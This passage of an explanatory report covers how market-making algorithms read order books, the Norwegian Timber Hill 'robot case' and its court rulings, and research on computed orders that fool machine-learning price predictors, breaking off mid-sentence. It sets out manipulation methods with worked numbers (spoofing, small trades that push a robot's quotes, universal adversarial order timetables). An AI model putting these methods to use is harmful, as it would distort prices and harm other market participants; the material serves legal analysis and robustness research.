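# Misleading rival trading algorithms by placing orders in a financial market

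## How market-making algorithms read an order book

A trading algorithm is a computer program that determines which orders to send to a financial market, at what price and when. Many of these programs track other traders' orders, because those orders often help predict the next price change. A trader can therefore send orders that alter a rival program's calculations, causing it to adjust its own prices, and then profit from the adjusted prices. Adversarial order flow means orders sent mainly to profit in this way.

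A market maker keeps both a buy order and a sell order in the market and earns the gap between the two prices. Its program has to post prices all day and revise them within fractions of a second, based on whatever the market shows at that moment, which makes market makers a natural target for misleading orders.

### Orders and queues

The market displays an order book, which lists all waiting buy and sell orders for an asset by price and size. More than half of the world's financial markets use electronic order books, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015).

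A trader who will pay at most 100.00 for a share sends a limit order at that price. If nobody is offering to sell at 100.00 or less, the order joins a queue at 100.00 and waits until a seller trades against it or its owner cancels it. A trader who wants to buy immediately sends a market order, which trades against the cheapest waiting sell orders. The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders. The spread is the difference between them, and the mid-price is halfway between them. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. On the American exchange Nasdaq, a tick is one cent, and orders at the same price trade in the order they arrived.

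Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2023), in *Limit Order Book Simulations*, sort the events that can change an order book into limit orders, market orders and cancellations. A market buy order large enough to take every share at the ask raises the ask to the next occupied price, while a smaller one only shortens the queue. The mid-price therefore changes only when the queue at the best bid or ask empties or someone posts a better price, though the book changes often in the meantime. In a month of data on 50 American stocks, Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The price impact of order book events*, counted roughly 40 changes in the best quotes for every trade.

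### The market maker's two risks

A market maker that buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.02 keeps two cents a share. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most trading venues (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Their programs adjust quotes in milliseconds.

However, buyers and sellers do not arrive in matched pairs. Once its buy order has traded, the market maker holds shares it bought only to resell. It then faces inventory risk, the risk that the price will fall before a buyer arrives.

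The market maker's other risk is adverse selection, which means trading with someone better informed. For example, a seller who knows that bad news is coming can sell to the maker at 100.00 just before the price drops to 99.90. In Glosten and Milgrom's classic 1985 model, which Aldridge summarises, a dealer knows that some customers know more than it does, and the spread compensates it for what it loses to them. Some traders may be better informed only because they are faster. When public news changes the value of an asset, every waiting quote becomes outdated, and the first trader to reach the exchange can trade against it. The two risks also compound each other. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) describes informed traders who load the maker with inventory shortly before the price moves against it.

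For *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) spent a week in February 2024 placing small live orders at the best bid and ask for a Bitcoin futures contract on Binance. From the results they extracted the record of the simplest possible market maker, one that posts on both sides and, after a trade, posts only on the side that brings its holding back to zero. It lost almost 60% in about three days and seven hours, even with the rebates the exchange pays on waiting orders. Too often the price moved away after one order had traded, so the maker had to complete the pair at a loss.

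### The Avellaneda-Stoikov rule

The standard treatment of inventory risk comes from Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*. Their maker first works out a reservation price, its private valuation of the asset given what it already holds:

r = s − q γ σ² (T − t)

Here s is the mid-price and q is the inventory, which is negative if the maker has sold more than it owned. The risk aversion γ measures how much the maker dislikes uncertain profits, σ² is the variance of the price per unit of time, and T − t is the time left until the maker closes its accounts. A maker with no inventory values the asset at the mid-price. One that holds stock values it lower, and one that is short values it higher. The difference from the mid-price grows with risk aversion, variance and the time left. It shrinks to zero at time T because the model values any remaining inventory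 at the mid-price then, so a position held for only one more minute carries little risk.

The maker then places its two quotes at equal distances around r, with a total spread of

γ σ² (T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where k describes how quickly trades dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price. With the values that Avellaneda and Stoikov used in their simulations (s = 100, γ = 0.1, σ = 2, k = 1.5 and one full period to run), each unit of inventory lowers the reservation price by 0.40. A maker that holds two units values the asset at 99.20 and quotes about 98.35 to buy and 100.05 to sell. The sell quote sits almost on the mid-price, where a buyer will probably take it, and the buy quote is far out of the way. Over 1,000 simulated runs this maker earned 65.0 on average, against 68.4 for one that kept the same average spread centred on the mid-price. For that sacrifice of about 5% it roughly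 halved the variation in its profit, from a standard deviation of 12.7 to 6.6.

The rule is still in use. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) adapts it to markets in which people trade on the probability of an event. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) lists tick size, queue priority, order size and fees among the rule's omissions. More important for this report, the rule does not forecast the price. It takes s from the market and treats every later movement as random, so the maker has no defence against adverse selection.

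Makers close part of that gap by replacing s with a better estimate. In practice, the reference price around which they quote accounts for the difference in volume between the two sides of the book, as Ramachandran (2026) notes in *Algorithmic Market Making Can Lead to Rough Volatility Through the Order Book*. Other people's orders affect the maker's prices through this estimate.

### The features, and a worked example

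A feature is a number that an algorithm computes from market data and bases its decisions on. The mid-price and the maker's own inventory are features, and both already appear in the formula for r. Order-book imbalance compares the sizes of the two queues:

imbalance = (bid size − ask size) / (bid size + ask size)

It runs from −1, when nearly all the size is on the sell side, to 1, when nearly all of it is on the buy side. The size-weighted price, which traders also call the microprice, turns the same comparison into a price:

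weighted price = (bid size × ask price + ask size × bid price) / (bid size + ask size)

In the weighted price, the bid size is the weight on the ask price and the ask size is the weight on the bid price, because the shorter queue will probably empty first. If buy orders total many more shares than sell orders, the sell queue is more likely to run out first, and the price then rises. The weighted price equals the mid-price plus the imbalance times half the spread.

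Another feature is the direction of recent trades: the amount traders have bought with market orders minus the amount they have sold, with older trades given less weight. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, built an elaborate version for two cryptocurrency pairs. They added up past orders by size and let the weight of each one decay exponentially with its age, at three speeds, the slowest with a time constant of a tenth of a second. For limit orders the weight also fell with distance from the mid-price, at four different rates, so orders some way from the best price still counted, but for less. Counting both sides of the book and the spread, this gave 31 features, from which a neural network predicted how far the mid-price would move in the next second. Makers also follow the trend of the mid-price.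 In Ramachandran's model they respond to a rising price by moving their sell orders further away and their buy orders closer.

Suppose the bid is 100.00 and the ask is 100.02, with 500 shares waiting at each. The imbalance is 0 and the weighted price is 100.01, the same as the mid-price. A trader then adds buy orders for another 1,500 shares at 100.00. The imbalance becomes (2,000 − 500) / 2,500 = 0.6 and the weighted price becomes 100.016, though nothing has traded and the mid-price has not moved.

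A market maker with no inventory quotes one cent either side of the weighted price, rounded to the nearest cent. Its bid was at 100.00 and its offer at 100.02. Its new targets are 100.006 and 100.026, so it moves the bid to 100.01 and the offer to 100.03. A seller can now get one cent more from it.

The effect also works on a maker with inventory, because the maker adds both adjustments together. If the inventory term is 0.2 cents for every hundred shares held, a maker holding 300 shares would lower its reference price by 0.6 cents to help sell them. The 1,500 new shares on the bid raise the reference price by the same amount, so the maker keeps quoting as if it held no inventory.

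### Three channels into the maker's numbers

Another trader can change these features by placing visible orders, trading or cancelling orders. Each example in the table starts from the balanced book of 500 shares on each side.

| Event | Bid size | Ask size | Imbalance | Weighted price | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100.010 | 0 |
| New buy orders for 1,500 shares at the bid | 2,000 | 500 | 0.60 | 100.016 | 0 |
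| A market order buys 300 shares | 500 | 200 | 0.43 | 100.014 | 300 |
| An owner cancels sell orders for 300 shares | 500 | 200 | 0.43 | 100.014 | 0 |

Displayed size costs nothing to post, but the 1,500 shares are a binding offer to buy, and a large seller could fill the whole order. A completed trade costs money immediately, because the buyer pays the ask and then holds the shares. It also affects the maker in more ways than displayed size or a cancellation does. It shortens the ask queue and tilts the record of recent trades towards buying, and if the maker was the seller, it also reduces the maker's inventory, which raises the reservation price further. A cancellation leaves the same queues as the trade without any shares changing hands, but the trader must already have had orders in the book, and those might have traded.

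Cont and colleagues combine limit orders, trades and cancellations into one measure, order flow imbalance. It rises when size joins the bid or leaves the ask and falls in the opposite cases, and it treats size removed by a trade the same as size removed by a cancellation. Within ten-second intervals, it accounted for 65% of the variation in price changes on average. Some of that is circular, since an order that changes the best price counts as both cause and effect. When they left such orders out for a subsample of the stocks, the figure was still between 35% and 60%. The same imbalance moved prices further when the queues were short. A separate paper with the same main title, *The price impact of order book events* (2009), compared the kinds of order directly and found that limit orders move prices almost as much as market orders do, so an algorithm that looked only at trades would miss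 much of what drives the price.

### Why a maker cannot ignore the signals

A maker could protect itself from misleading orders by disregarding imbalance altogether. The trouble is that imbalance usually means something. Gould and Bonart took ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014, sampled the imbalance at a random moment before each of 25,200 mid-price changes per stock, and fitted a curve for the probability that the change would be upward:

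probability of a rise = 1 / (1 + e^−(x₀ + x₁ × imbalance))

The slope x₁ was positive for all ten stocks. For Microsoft it was 2.49, so an imbalance of 0.6, as in the example, gives a probability of about 82% that the next move is up. For Google it was 0.54, which gives 59%. The difference is related to tick size relative to share price. Microsoft's share price was low enough for a one-cent tick to matter, so thousands of shares queued at each best price and the spread was seldom more than a tick. Google's spread averaged 36 cents and its queues about 130 shares, and such short queues are less useful for predicting the next move.

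If a market maker in a stock like Microsoft leaves its sell order at 100.02 despite such an imbalance, it is selling just before a probable rise, and faster traders who read the book will buy from it. The maker also cannot wait to see whether the orders behind the imbalance are genuine because, according to *Instantaneous order impact and high-frequency strategy optimization in limit order books* (2017), imbalance loses all its predictive value once the mid-price has changed twice.

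A market maker that reads the imbalance can still lose money. When Albers and colleagues restricted their simple market maker to orders that the imbalance favoured, it lost slightly more per trade than before (0.47 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, against 0.43). Everyone can see the imbalance, and the orders it favours tend to trade only when the imbalance's prediction turns out to be wrong. The Nasdaq figures support the narrower claim that a market maker that ignores imbalance misprices its quotes in a way that others can predict.

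The signal is informative partly because limit orders are binding, so most people who offer to buy 1,500 shares are prepared to own them. It may also be informative because other traders react to it. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) reports that market participants start to anticipate the next price move when the imbalance is strong. If so, an imbalance with no real demand behind it could still move the price because enough algorithms respond to it.

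Ordinary trading also moves prices. The change in price that a trader's own orders cause is called market impact, and a pension fund buying a large stake would rather have none. In adversarial order flow, the trader places orders to make another algorithm react. The best-known variety is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, to give a false picture of supply or demand. A spoofer with shares to sell would post the 1,500-share buy order from the example, sell to the maker at 100.01 instead of 100.00, and cancel the buy order. The bid then returns to 100.00, leaving the maker with shares it bought for a cent more. Cancelling an order does not prove spoofing, because makers routinely cancel and replace their own orders within seconds, so the legal test is intent. Some adversarial order flow involves no cancelled orders. For example, a trader can buy a few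 shares at the ask, wait for the maker to raise its quotes, and sell a larger holding at the higher price.

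## Two Norwegian day traders and Timber Hill's pricing robot

In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other found that they could raise a market maker's prices by buying a few shares from it, and then sell it a larger holding at the higher price. Both exploited this flaw, and prosecutors charged them with market manipulation. On 2 May 2012, the Norwegian Supreme Court acquitted them by three votes to two. In the full judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), they appear only as A and B, but Finextra, a news site for the financial industry, named them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

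The two men traded against Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. Its program, which the court called a share robot, acted as market maker all day in certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The men watched its orders and saw that it moved both its buy and sell quotes after every trade, regardless of the trade's size or whether it had used up the robot's whole order.

A market maker has good reason to raise its quotes after selling shares. Under the Avellaneda-Stoikov rule, however, selling 10 shares raises the quotes a hundredth as much as selling 1,000. Timber Hill's robot made the full adjustment even for a few shares.

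### The three phases

The men began by buying a relatively large block at the robot's normal price. The robot raised both quotes, and the trade confirmation showed the buyer that Timber Hill was the seller. The men then bought small amounts, always fewer shares than the robot was offering. Each time, the robot deleted the rest of its sell order and posted new, higher quotes. Once its bid was high enough, the men sold everything back to it, in several trades if necessary. The robot lowered its quotes as they sold, so the last shares sold for less than the first.

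Suppose the robot bids 100.00 kroner and asks 100.50, offers to trade 1,000 shares on each side, and raises both quotes by 0.20 after each purchase and lowers them by 0.20 after each sale. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100.50, which lifts the bid to 100.20. Selling now would lose 300 kroner, so the trader instead buys 10 shares five times, at 100.70, 100.90, 101.10, 101.30 and 101.50, and the bid climbs to 101.20. The trader sells 1,000 shares at that price and the remaining 50 at 101.00.

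The block earned 700 kroner and the small purchases lost 5, for a profit of 695 before commission. The trader made those purchases only for their effect on the robot, and each one added 200 kroner to what the robot would pay for the block. If the robot had shifted its quotes in proportion to the size of each trade, by the same 0.20 kroner for a 1,000-share trade, the sequence would have lost about 325 kroner.

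The men also ran the pattern in reverse. They sold a block, pushed the robot's quotes down with small sales and bought the shares back at a lower price. Both versions are trade-based manipulation in the economic sense, which means moving a price with real trades to profit from the movement. Neither is spoofing, because the men did not have to cancel any orders.

The method needed illiquid shares, which few people trade. The men used Hafslund's B shares, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell's B shares. In a heavily traded share, other sellers would have undercut the robot's raised ask, and the small purchases would have gone to them. Other holders might also have sold to the robot at its raised bid before the day traders did. For the same reason the men had to be quick, and they usually completed the sequence within a few minutes.

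The indictment covered 42 instances for B and 30 for A, most of which made money. B's gross gains were 243,000 kroner and A's were 156,442, an average of between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance before commission.

The exchange noticed the pattern early, its surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and staff discussed the matter repeatedly from December 2007. On 14 March 2008, trading in Odfjell's B shares became so heavy and volatile that the head of surveillance halted it. Falkenberg Kjøde (2010) reported in *Robotsaken* ("the robot case"), a presentation on the exchange's investigation, that the exchange had examined well over 100 instances. In most of them, the same three member firms accounted for 80 to 90% of the volume.

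### Conviction, acquittal and a second acquittal

In October 2010 the Oslo District Court gave B a suspended sentence of 120 days in prison and confiscated 165,000 kroner from him. It gave A a suspended sentence of 90 days and confiscated 105,000 kroner. According to the extracts that Falkenberg Kjøde quoted, the court reasoned that the men had made the small purchases purely to make the robot react. It added that such trading could grow if the law allowed it, and that the resulting volatility could weaken trust in the market and deter people from investing in the shares.

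Both men appealed. Shortly before the hearing they dropped their challenge to the facts, so only the law remained in dispute. The Court of Appeal acquitted them in October 2011, and the prosecution then appealed to the Supreme Court.

Norway's Securities Trading Act banned market manipulation using wording from a 2003 EU directive, which Norway followed as a member of the European Economic Area. The ban covered trades or orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, found that the conduct fitted both descriptions. In *Robotsaken*, a talk given a month after the judgment, the prosecutor counted all five judges as agreeing with Webster on this (Knudsen, 2012).

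Webster considered whether the trades sent misleading signals. She noted that many short-term traders buy shares only to profit from a swing in the price, which is lawful, whereas these men made their small purchases to create the swing. The expert witnesses thought that a rational observer would see through the pattern, because someone who wanted the shares would not buy part of the cheapest offer and then pay more for the next lot. Webster answered that only a trained observer would see this. Other traders could see that all the purchases came through one broker, but not that one person was behind them. She also held that real trades can be manipulation even when the trader risks a loss, and these men had sometimes lost money.

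The Court of Appeal had ruled that a price counts as artificial only if it stays at the false level for some time. Webster disagreed and cited a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a trader who held a share's price at 73 euros for one second. The trader bought 4,350 shares within that second and gained almost 10% when the price settled at 80.15 euros soon afterwards.

### Why the majority acquitted

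Norwegian courts do not convict people for conduct that a statute's words cover but that the legislature did not mean to make criminal. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012), in its English summary of the case, calls this principle a general reservation of unlawfulness. Webster thought the manipulation ban needed such a limit because, read literally, it covers ordinary trading. For example, an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to keep the price from rising gives a misleading picture of demand, and nobody prosecutes that.

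The Act had its own exception for traders who could show a legitimate reason and whose conduct the regulator had approved as accepted market practice, but the regulator had not approved anything like this. Webster held that the unwritten principle could still apply, and that the most important considerations were how the market viewed the conduct and whether it had harmed, or could have harmed, the market.

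The men clearly intended to move the price and had no respectable purpose in doing so, which counted against them. Under the Act's regulations, courts were also to consider whether trades within a short period had caused a price change that later reversed, as the men's trades had.

The experts and some market participants, however, regarded the conduct as generally accepted. The men had traded openly and given no false information. They were small traders who could do little damage. The experts believed that nobody else had taken their purchases as a sign that the price was too low, because the men mostly bought less than the robot offered. Buying everything at the best price might have given that impression.

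Webster's argument about harm is hard to reconcile with her earlier finding. She reasoned that the trades fell under the ban because most observers would not see through them and the activity could suggest special interest in the shares. But in arguing that the trades did little harm, she accepted that they had sent no misleading signal of a price rise. These points could be consistent if the first concerned what might have happened and the second what did happen, but she also wrote that the trades had little *potential* to harm the market. Her discussion of harm also omits the trading halt, during which nobody could trade Odfjell's B shares on the exchange. She reached her conclusion "under tvil" (with doubt). Judges Endresen and Falkanger joined her.

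### The dissent

Judge Tønder, joined by Judge Tjomsland, would have convicted. He accepted that the ban might have some unwritten limit, but he wanted to keep it narrow. The directive was meant to give the whole European Economic Area one set of rules, and the Norwegian government had said when it introduced them that it did not want weaker protection than its neighbours had. An exception developed by Norwegian judges would conflict with both aims.

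He then asked whether the men had a legitimate reason. Norwegian law had long accepted some trades that push a price away from its natural level, such as purchases to stabilise a share's price after a company issues new shares. Those trades serve a purpose other than profiting from the price change, whereas A and B had created artificial prices only to profit from them.

Tønder did not think it mattered that the men were small traders. They had traded commercially, 42 times in one case and 30 in the other, and he saw no basis for a volume threshold below which such trading became lawful. The lack of proven losses to anyone except Timber Hill did not help them either, since such losses are difficult to establish. He pointed out that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and that swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives,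 whose prices depended on that share.

He found it unclear whether the people in the industry who approved had been judging this kind of trading in general or the limited damage from these particular trades. Either way, the regulator had not accepted the practice. He also doubted that "full openness" was an apt description.

Tønder is more persuasive about size. If a method is lawful because each person who uses it is small, the law cannot stop many small traders from using it, and two had already adopted it independently. Webster is more persuasive about the breadth of the ban. Its wording also covers an investor who splits up an order, so courts need some way to distinguish this from manipulation, and in 2012 neither the directive nor the official guidance helped much.

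### Whether exploiting a bad program is fair competition

Theory, Culture & Society's *Jakob Arnoldi on High Frequency Trading* introduces a 2015 article about people who try to mislead trading algorithms into making mistakes. Critics of algorithmic trading often worry about the reverse, that it lets algorithms manipulate markets. The Norwegian public sympathized with the two day traders, and AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reported that traders there had come to see them as Robin Hood figures.

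Webster made the most careful version of the fair-competition argument. She reasoned that much ordinary trading is predicting what others will do and adapting to it. A firm that automates its trading chooses how elaborate its program is, and a simple one may make commercial sense even if some counterparties profit from its flaws, because fixing them would cost more. She was reluctant to let the criminal law restrict how other investors adapt to a pattern the firm itself had programmed. She also thought the outcome was good for the market, since Timber Hill stopped its irrational adjustments. The court's English summary states without qualification that the men did not in effect manipulate but reacted to an inefficiency, whereas in the judgment itself Webster wrote only that one could also put it that way.

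The defence compared the robot to a bad trader, whom anyone may exploit. Tønder rejected the comparison, arguing that a human trader who lost money on every such exchange would soon stop, but the robot went on for months because the people responsible for it did not notice. Each episode also showed everyone else false prices, which he considered more important than the quality of the programming. If the men had wanted to expose the flaw, they could have reported it to the regulator.

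His point about learning is weaker than it looks. Timber Hill employed people who could read its trading results. The traders' gross gains of about 400,000 kroner over four months may have been too small to alarm them, or the firm may have been willing to bear the loss. A company that leaves a program unattended has a weak claim to special protection. Falkenberg Kjøde reported that many people had asked the exchange whether Timber Hill had broken a duty of care, though prosecutors chose not to charge the firm.

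The men were charged with manipulating the market, not with cheating Timber Hill. Falkenberg Kjøde insisted on this distinction, which the District Court had also drawn. On that view, the victim's carelessness is no defence, because other people also rely on the price. His figures imply that in most instances 10 to 20% of the volume came from firms outside the three main ones, so other people were trading in these shares at around the same time, though how many of them dealt at a distorted price is unknown. The fair-competition argument is therefore a good answer to a complaint from Timber Hill, but it is weaker if anyone else complains.

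### After the Market Abuse Regulation

The EU has since replaced the directive with the Market Abuse Regulation, which also applies as law in Norway and defines manipulation more broadly. The finding that the traders' conduct fell within the ban should easily hold under the new rules. The acquittal is less likely to hold because it depended on an unwritten limit in Norwegian law, and Tønder's argument for uniform treatment is stronger now that every country in the European Economic Area applies the same text.

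Norway's finance ministry upheld a penalty of 100,000 kroner against a private investor for purchases much like those of the second phase (Finansdepartementet, 2025). He began 2023 with 150,000 shares in the company Hynion and made 196 purchases that year of less than 250 kroner each. About 125 of them raised the price by at least 1%. He paid more than 7,500 kroner in commission for shares worth 6,090 kroner, and the ministry concluded that he had no real wish to buy them. It accepted that every trade affects the price and that this alone is not manipulation, but found that purchases without real buying interest gave a misleading signal.

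The investor was fined even though he was a small trader making real purchases. However, unlike the Norwegians, he was not trading against a flawed robot, and an administrative fine requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, directly addressed the 2012 judgment in a later case about a day trader who influenced other traders' algorithms using only orders. Its decision to fine him, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, describes a morning in August 2024 when he placed a series of sell orders in the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore. Other traders' orders followed, and the best ask fell from 17.96 kroner to 17.78 within 17 seconds. He then bought at 17.76 and cancelled his original sell orders a second later. Over 55 minutes he entered or changed orders 644 times, made 33 trades in the opposite direction and earned 10,189 kroner. Beichmann and Skaane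 (2026) presented the decision at a regulator's seminar in *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon*, which marks two other manipulation decisions as under appeal, but not this one.

Finanstilsynet gave three reasons why the Timber Hill judgment did not help him. He had placed and withdrawn orders, while A and B had made real trades. The court had applied older, narrower rules. And the market did not generally accept what he did. The first reason does not apply to A and B's method. The decision and the Hynion fine suggest that A and B's trades would probably bring a penalty today, but neither case shows how a court would treat real trades against a badly designed robot.

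The 2012 judgment would give even less support to a fast program that learned such tricks for itself. Suppose the program tried small trades against many market makers, found those that overreacted and repeated the three phases across hundreds of shares. Webster's point about adapting to a programmed pattern would still apply, since the program would only be adapting. Her point about harm would mostly not apply, because it relied on the men being small traders who left part of each order untouched. A program that maximises profit would take the whole order whenever that was more profitable. It could also do a great deal of damage before Timber Hill's staff noticed the losses, which makes Tønder's argument about the slowness of human correction stronger than it was in 2008.

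The owner of a trading program could not escape the wording of the ban by saying that nobody had told the program to manipulate. Webster read the ban as being about effects, so a trader can breach it without intending to, although punishing someone for the breach is a separate matter. Falkenberg Kjøde thought it irrelevant whether a person or a machine starts the manipulation, and he expected the District Court's conviction, if it became final, to be useful in cases of manipulation by machines. The acquittal removed that precedent. Knudsen, who had lost the case, asked in his talk whether anyone was now free to manipulate the market when the counterparty is a robot. He thought it would depend on the facts of each case, and he pointed to the majority's doubt, the dissent and the EU regulation then on its way.

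## Computed orders that fool a price predictor

The Norwegian traders found the flaw in Timber Hill's robot by watching its quotes. Many other trading programs forecast prices with machine-learning models, whose flaws are much harder to see because each forecast can depend on thousands of numbers. But an attacker with a copy of such a model can calculate which orders would change its forecast.

### Adversarial examples

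An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model get it wrong. Most early research concerned image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes a person would not notice.

The calculation is possible because a trained model is a fixed formula. For any input, the attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how much the model's error would grow if each number in the input rose slightly. The attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that increases the error, then recalculates the gradient and repeats until the prediction changes.

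Small changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect because they all push the output in the same direction. For example, a model might multiply each of 6,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Raising the inputs with positive weights by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1 raises the total by 6. If each input were instead raised or lowered by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.08. A model can therefore perform well on noisy data and still be easy to mislead.

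Attackers usually have only indirect control over what a model receives. For example, someone who puts stickers on a stop sign does not know the angle or light in which a car's camera will see it. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) argues that attackers have more direct control in an order book. The exchange sends everyone the same data, so an attacker's orders go straight into the victim's model. But those orders may trade and cost the attacker money, and the attacker does not know what the market will do next.

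### The experiment on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order-book data for three stocks from September and October 2019, taking the first hour of each trading day. For each stock, they trained models on 16 days and tested them on four. The models predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers set the thresholds so that "about the same" was correct a third of the time, and guessing would score 33.3%.

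The input was one minute of a single number, sampled every hundredth of a second:

size-weighted average = sum of (price × size) / sum of sizes, over the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices

Unlike the microprice, this average multiplies each price by the size waiting at that same price. In the earlier example, adding 1,500 shares to the bid raised the microprice, but it would have lowered the size-weighted average from 100.010 to 100.004. The average was also the "price" that the models predicted, so a forecast of a rise could be correct even if neither the bid nor the ask went up.

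They trained three models for each stock. The simplest was linear. The second was a feed-forward neural network, which processes the whole minute at once, and the third was a recurrent network, which reads the minute in order and keeps a running memory.

The attacker could add whole numbers of shares at any of the 20 prices. Each order stayed in all later snapshots until someone traded at its price, at which point the simulation treated it as filled. The total value of the attacker's orders could not exceed $100,000. For each one-minute sample, the attack took up to 200 gradient steps and stopped as soon as the forecast was wrong.

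| Stock | Model | Accuracy, unaltered | With random orders | With computed orders | Capital, computed orders | Share of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Feed-forward | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Recurrent | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 | 0.6% |
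| General Electric | Feed-forward | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | Recurrent | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | Feed-forward | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | Recurrent | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

On Ford, about $24,000 of orders cut the feed-forward network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. That network was the most accurate of the three on Ford and General Electric before the attack and the least accurate afterwards.

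Predictions for Nvidia were harder to manipulate because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded at about a fifth of Ford's volume. An attacker cannot order a fraction of a share, and each whole Nvidia share moved the average too much for fine adjustments.

The random orders were worth over $2 million in every case, yet they changed accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models withstand noise but not cleverly placed orders. The small changes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that starts at 36.6% can lose only about three points before it does no better than guessing, which scores 33.3%. The feed-forward network on Ford fell to 33.1%, so the random orders may have removed its entire advantage over guessing.

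The result for the computed orders is better supported. Scrambling the forecasts could not lower accuracy to 7.2%, so the attack must have specifically overturned correct ones. On Ford, it overturned about 80% of the feed-forward network's correct forecasts.

### An attack prepared in advance

This attack needs information that no trader has. It uses the correct prediction, and it chooses orders for the beginning of the minute after seeing how the minute ends. It also requires access to the victim's model, which a trading firm would keep secret. Goldblum and colleagues call the scenario entirely unrealistic and treat it as a way to test a model for weaknesses.

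They therefore built a second version, a universal attack, which is a fixed timetable of how many shares to add at each moment of the minute and how many price levels from the best price to place them. They computed it by averaging gradient steps over many samples from the training days, with a penalty for taking up much of the book. The goal was to make the model produce one chosen forecast, such as a fall. They then ran the same timetable on the test days, including against models they had not used to compute it.

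For Ford, the timetable computed on the feed-forward network switched 36.1% of that network's forecasts to the one the attacker chose, along with 40.5% of the recurrent network's and 11.9% of the linear model's. A timetable computed on the linear model switched 9.5% of that model's forecasts, 23.8% of the feed-forward network's and 31.2% of the recurrent network's. The added orders made up about 1% of the book. The recurrent network had seemed the most robust under the first attack, probably because the attacker could learn little from its gradients, a problem avoided by computing the orders on another model.

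These success rates cover only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the target, and the models were correct little more than a third of the time. An attacker who wants a rival program to predict a fall needs to know how often it ends up predicting one, whether or not its original forecast was right, and these rates don't measure that.

The timetables made some sense to a human reader. One timetable, computed to produce a forecast of a fall, added sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues compare such patterns to spoofing and suggest that an optimising program can arrive at known manipulation methods by itself. They are less clear about why the pattern works. In one place they say it imitates downward momentum, and in another they say the network predicts that the average will return to its earlier level.

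### From a wrong forecast to a profit

All the attacked models were barely better than chance. Goldblum and colleagues chose simple models as a testbed and did not try to match what trading firms use, though they note that even profitable models typically beat the baseline by only a few points. A small change can overturn a forecast that is nearly a toss-up, so the dollar amounts may be a poor guide to what it would take to fool a stronger model.

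The data were also recorded, so other traders could not trade against the added orders, copy them or move away from them, and the correct answer stayed the same whatever the attacker did. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit by adding orders to markets that a neural network generates message by message. It runs each market twice from the same starting point, with the added orders visible to the network in one run and hidden in the other, so that the difference isolates the reaction. It has not yet tested displayed orders that someone later cancels, only market orders.

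In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) put computed orders into a simple simulated market that did react. It had 40 investors with fixed views and one market maker, which raised its quotes when the book held more buy orders than sell orders and lowered them when it held fewer. The attacker did not know this rule. It trained its own model to predict the next price move from the visible book, worked out which changes to the book would mislead that model, and placed one-lot orders to imitate those changes.

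The maker's average profit fell to 67% of what it earned without the attacker. When an agent placed similar orders at random instead, profit fell to 71%, so calculating the orders added little. The attacker lost about 50,000 per simulation on average, compared with the 177,000 the maker earned when undisturbed. The other investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

Results with a stronger forecaster are mixed. In *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 795 million messages for seven Nasdaq stocks from October 2025 to January 2026. The network uses the last 512 order-book messages to predict whether the price will rise, fall or change little over the next 100, with a balanced accuracy of 47.2%. They added hypothetical messages to the end of real sequences and measured how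 much the forecast shifted on a scale from −1 (certain fall) to 1 (certain rise).

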